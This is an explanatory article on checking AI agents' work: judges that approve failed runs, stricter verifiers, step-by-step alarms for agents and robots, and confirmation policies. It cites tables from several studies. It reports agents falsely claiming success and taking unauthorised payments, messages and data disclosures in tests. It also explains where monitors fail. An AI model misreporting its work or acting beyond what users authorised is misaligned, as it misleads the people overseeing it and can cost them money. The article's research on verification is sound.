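A judge that receives only the last screenshot and the agent's closing message would see a spreadsheet with every invoice marked as paid. Comparing the payments with the original invoices would reveal the error, but the money would already have left the account.

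### How many of the agent's own errors a check catches

A verifier can be very accurate and still be of little use. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 invoice totals and gets 20 wrong, all of them on blurred scans. A second reading gets the other 980 right but repeats the agent's mistake on 14 of the 20. The second reading is 98.6% accurate but catches only 6 of the 20 errors (30%).

A check catches a smaller share of the agent's mistakes when the two tend to fail on the same inputs. If their errors were independent, a second reading with a 2% error rate would catch nearly all the mistakes. An engineer therefore has to measure the share on errors the agent actually made, because a test on randomly chosen invoices would mostly measure how well the check reads clear ones.

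Catching an error also helps only if the agent responds to it, and household planners often ignored what their tools returned.

### Judges that approve too much

Developers often use a VLM to judge whether an agent has completed a whole task. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested such judges on about 1,300 recorded runs of web and desktop tasks. Each judge received the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions. The paper compared the judges' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own scripts, which can read the true state of the software.

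The judges accepted far too many failed runs, a tendency the researchers call *agreement bias*. In one case, an agent that had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind took the first search result without sorting by price, and the judge approved. In another, the judge approved an answer that nothing in the recorded run supported.

The remedy is to split the judgement into two steps. The model first receives only the task and limited context, such as the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt would involve. It then receives the whole run and judges it using that description. For the shopping task, it might write that the agent should sort by price. Because it writes this before seeing the run, it can't tailor the description to excuse an agent that didn't sort.

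| Judge | Failed runs caught, one step | Failed runs caught, two steps | Successful runs accepted, one step | Successful runs accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 51% | 96% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

The largest gains were 25 percentage points in failures caught and 14 points in overall accuracy, both for GPT-4.1 Mini. The weakest judge in the paper's results caught only 34% of failures, although the paper describes failure detection "as low as 50%". Stronger judges did better, so current models may have less of this bias. But the bias was worse when the agent being judged was stronger, perhaps because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes.

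Taking a majority vote among several verdicts barely helped, raising the share of failed web runs caught from 47% to 48%. A single verdict on a failed run was right only about half the time, and voting cannot help when wrong verdicts are as common as right ones. Using a judge from another company did not remove the bias either. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 also approved too many failures by agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and UI-TARS.

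A judge with agreement bias may see that the agent never sorted by price and pass it anyway. Writing down the requirements first should help with that. It probably won't help when the judge shares the agent's misreading, such as reading 1,830 as 1,380, because it adds no new evidence.

Andrade and colleagues also had the judges supervise agents during their tasks, so that an agent could backtrack when the judge objected.

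| | No judge | One-step judge | Two-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks completed | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| Desktop tasks completed | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Simulated robot task completed | 24% | 16% | 32% |
| Text processed on web tasks | 1× | 1.5× | 2.2× |

The one-step judge made the web agent 50% more expensive for a gain of one percentage point. The robot results are less certain. All the percentages for that task are even numbers, which is consistent with only 50 trials. If so, the two-step judge's gain would be four trials.

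### Better use of the same screenshots

A more elaborate judge can catch more failures from the same record. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft researchers built for web tasks. It also writes its requirements from the task alone. When a model wrote and scored the requirements in a single step, it tailored them to what the agent had done.

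The Universal Verifier then rates how relevant every screenshot is to each requirement and examines the most relevant ones for each. This matters in long runs, where the decisive evidence may be on one screen in the middle. It scores the requirements twice, with and without the screenshots, to expose claims that the screenshots don't support. A separate pass looks for side effects nobody asked for, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, and might have flagged the 72 eggs.

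The table compares the Universal Verifier with two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, both in their original form and running on GPT-5.2, the model the Universal Verifier uses. The *false-positive rate* is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts. Human reviewers supplied the correct verdicts.

| Judge | False positives, 140 in-house runs | False positives, 106 other runs | Successes rejected, in-house | Successes rejected, other |
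|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, original | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, original | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the design, because the newer model improved the older judges' overall agreement with people only modestly. That is fair for overall agreement, but the newer model accounts for most of the difference in false positives on the in-house runs. It cut WebVoyager's rate there from 45% to 10%, partly by making it stricter about everything. On the other runs, the design made a large difference even with the same model. The samples are small, and 1% of the in-house failures is about one run.

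In exchange for its low false-positive rate, the Universal Verifier rejects nearly a third of successful runs. A developer choosing training examples can accept that, but it's probably unacceptable to a user whose agent would redo a third of its correct work, including purchases.

Human reviewers also judge too many tasks successful. When reviewers of the second set read the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. The researchers attribute this to the verifier finding failures the reviewers had missed. Some reviewers may also have deferred to a confident explanation, and only examining the website or application itself can confirm whether a task succeeded.

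### Looking inside the application

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier do that. Suppose the task is to save a note on a phone. VeriCUA first explores the phone to find which application handles notes and where it stores them. It then writes its requirements and picks a way to check each one, such as taking a new screenshot, reading a file or querying the application's database. If the text is on the screen but might not be saved, it reads the file.

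Several rules limit what the verifier can conclude:

- Each finding must cite a check that really ran. The software rejects any citation that matches no recorded check, which stops the verifier from relying on a file it never opened.
- The agent's own statement that it finished can suggest where to look, but cannot count as proof.
- One reading of stored data can confirm a requirement. Refuting one takes two separate checks.
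- If the evidence leaves a requirement unsettled and refutes none, VeriCUA abstains.

The comparison used Gemini 3 Flash for the agents and all the verifiers, so a better model cannot explain the differences. One alternative verifier was a plain VLM judge. For the other, a model wrote a program for each task to inspect the application's data, without exploring the application first.

| Software | False positives, VLM judge | False positives, generated program | False positives, VeriCUA | VeriCUA abstained |
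|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld desktop | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 22% |
| Scientific programs | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 30% |

To see what these rates mean for a user, suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and fails 300. On OSWorld, the VLM judge accepted 75% of successful runs (its *recall*), and VeriCUA accepted 71.3%.

| | VLM judge | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|
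| Successful runs accepted, out of 700 | 525 | 499 |
| Failed runs accepted, out of 300 | 84 | 42 |
| Share of accepted runs that failed | 14% | 8% |

The judge therefore cuts the failure rate among accepted runs from 30% to 14%, but it also rejects 175 good runs. With a weaker agent, more of the accepted runs would be failures. The published rates imply that about 56% of the real OSWorld runs failed, and that 32% of the runs the judge accepted were failures. For VeriCUA, that share was 20%.

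New evidence explains only part of the improvement. The generated programs also read the application's data, yet they were hardly better than the VLM judge, partly because a program written without first inspecting the application may look in the wrong place. When VeriCUA could read files as well as screens on the Android phone, it reached more verdicts and accepted more successes, but its false-positive rate stayed the same. Its strict rules and its abstentions, which count as rejections in the table, probably account for much of the drop in false positives. Reading the stored data lets it apply those strict rules while rejecting fewer successful runs.

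VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the runs in which the agent falsely reported success. The method needs deep access, such as administrator rights on the phone. An agent working on somebody else's website won't have that access, so a verifier may have only screenshots to check.

### Raising an alarm partway through

A verifier can also score the run after every step and stop it early. But false alarms add up over many steps, as misreadings do. If each of 20 steps has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of good runs would have at least one.

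Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, control the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Their method works with any verifier that produces scores. After each step it computes:

M = P(scores so far | the run will fail) ÷ P(scores so far | the run will succeed)

M starts at 1. If the first score is twice as likely in a run that will fail as in one that will succeed, M rises to 2. If the second score, given the first, is three times as likely in a run that will fail, M rises to 6. A score that is more likely in a run that will succeed lowers M. The run stops once M passes a threshold.

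The threshold comes from Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory. In runs that will succeed, the average value of M stays at 1 however many steps there are, like the average wealth of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. If the gambler can't borrow, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. Similarly, a threshold of 20 would set off an alarm in at most 5% of successful runs.

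This holds only if the probabilities are exact, but a simple classifier has to estimate them from past runs. The researchers therefore set the threshold from data. They take a separate set of successful runs, record the highest M in each, and choose a threshold that nearly all of these values stay below, with a margin to account for the sample size. At their settings, limiting false alarms to 10% takes at least 49 successful runs. A few hundred runs in total gave good results.

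On questions that require several searches, E-valuator with a 40% limit on false alarms stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw score instead stopped 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. A 40% limit would be far too lax for most robots, and the experiments covered only mathematics and question answering, not reading screens or moving objects.

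The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a test that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Swapping the two hypotheses limits missed failures instead, but removes the guarantee on false alarms. Neither version corrects for a verifier that makes the same mistakes as the agent. If both misread the invoice figure as 1,380, the scores will look like those of a successful run and M will stay low.

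### Watching a robot while it moves

Robots need faster monitors, because a bad movement may be over in a second. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two monitors. The *detector* uses a separate vision network to rate how much the current camera image resembles images from failed attempts. The *predictor* uses the image and the policy's proposed movement to estimate what the scene will be like afterwards, then rates that predicted scene, so it can raise an alarm before the arm moves.

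The table shows results for OpenVLA on simulated household tasks. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Alarm time is how far through a failed attempt the first alarm came, with missed failures counted as 100%.

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER, which looks for unfamiliar images and uncertain actions | 80.8% | 81% |
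| SAFE-MLP, which reads the policy's activations | 68.7% | 64% |
| ReAP, detector only | 74.4% | 45% |
| ReAP, detector and predictor | 77.0% | 33% |

FIPER was more accurate, but an alarm four-fifths of the way through an attempt may come after the failure has happened. Adding the predictor made ReAP's alarms earlier and slightly more accurate. ReAP's advantage depends on the policy. With the older π0, SAFE-MLP was about as accurate and raised alarms slightly earlier. ReAP also has to learn from recorded failures, which are expensive to collect on a real robot.

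Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, need only successful attempts. They trained a simple probe to estimate from π0.5's activations how much of the task remains:

remaining = 1 − (time so far ÷ total time)

If successful attempts average 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the robot is 30 percentage points behind, and a large enough gap sets off an alarm. The AUROC for telling failures from successes was 0.79 in simulation and 0.78 on real robots. The probe reads activations that the policy already computes, so it ran between 5 and 20,000 times faster than an external model.

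This should work well for a robot that gets stuck, but it may do worse on the arm that moves to the stove without the bowl. If the policy is acting as though it holds the bowl, its activations may indicate that the delivery is on schedule, and the probe would have no lag to detect. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report results for this kind of failure separately.

The same concern applies to *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which checks for unusual activations and for movement plans that contradict each other from one moment to the next. A policy can keep producing consistent plans for a bowl that isn't in its gripper. The gripper reading is a better check in that case, as long as a program other than the policy interprets it.

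Monitors can also become less reliable on new tasks. In the probe study's simulations, one monitor that flags unfamiliar images lost more than half of its advantage over guessing when applied to tasks it had not been trained on. Such a monitor can flag a new kitchen as a failure just because the images are unfamiliar.

### Asking the user

A user can tell the system what they wanted, which no camera or database records. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a model that follows a written policy on when to ask for confirmation while it operates a computer. On tests of this behavior, it scored 1.00 for financial transactions, 0.98 for high-stakes messages and 0.94 for other actions. If 0.94 means it asked 94% of the times it should have, and the misses were independent, it would ask every time in only 54% of tasks that required ten confirmations (0.94¹⁰).

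OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) goes further and measures what the policy prevents. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software, using ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items to invite mistakes, and counted outcomes the user had not authorised.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
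| Any of those counted | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. It helped Astra less, because Astra made far fewer mistakes without it. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. The mistakes also include errors of judgement as well as misread screens.

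How well a confirmation request catches an agent's perceptual error depends on what it shows the user. If the agent misreads an invoice and asks "Pay 1,380 for invoice 4?", a user who doesn't remember the correct amount will approve it. Showing the relevant part of the invoice beside the question would let the user check the amount.

### Delay, cost and actions that cannot be undone

A check is worth making if it prevents more loss than it causes:

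gain = P(error) × share caught × loss that can still be avoided − cost of the check

The table uses invented numbers, with a 2% chance of error, a check that catches 75% of errors, and a penalty of 1 per check. The penalty includes delay and false alarms.

| Check | Loss that can still be avoided | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before a payment of 500 | 500 | 6.5 |
| After the payment, if the bank recovers a fifth | 100 | 0.5 |
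| After a click that opens the wrong menu | 2 | −0.97 |

The same check is worth thirteen times as much before the payment as after it, and it wastes time for the menu. This favours putting slow, careful checks just before actions that are hard to undo, and catching easily corrected mistakes in the next screenshot.

Undoing a mistake can be hard even on a computer. OpenAI tested whether its models could reverse their own changes to files after a long session while leaving the user's work alone. GPT-5.5 did this perfectly in 52% of cases, up from 18% for GPT-5.4. The cases were deliberately difficult, but the results suggest that an agent that finds its mistake afterwards may do further damage while trying to fix it.

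Checks can have side effects. A robot that squeezes a wineglass to confirm its grip may break the glass. Sun and colleagues restrict their verifier to commands that only read data, and on Android it reads the clipboard last because reading the clipboard disturbs the screen.

Delay matters most for machines that cannot pause. A robot arm can usually hold still for a second while a larger model examines the scene. But a moving car needs monitors that run alongside the driving model, and it can slow down while a longer check finishes.

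The agent with the twenty invoices can check less often, because typing a total into a spreadsheet is easy to reverse. It could enter all twenty totals, then compare the finished sheet with the text of the invoice files once, just before the first payment.
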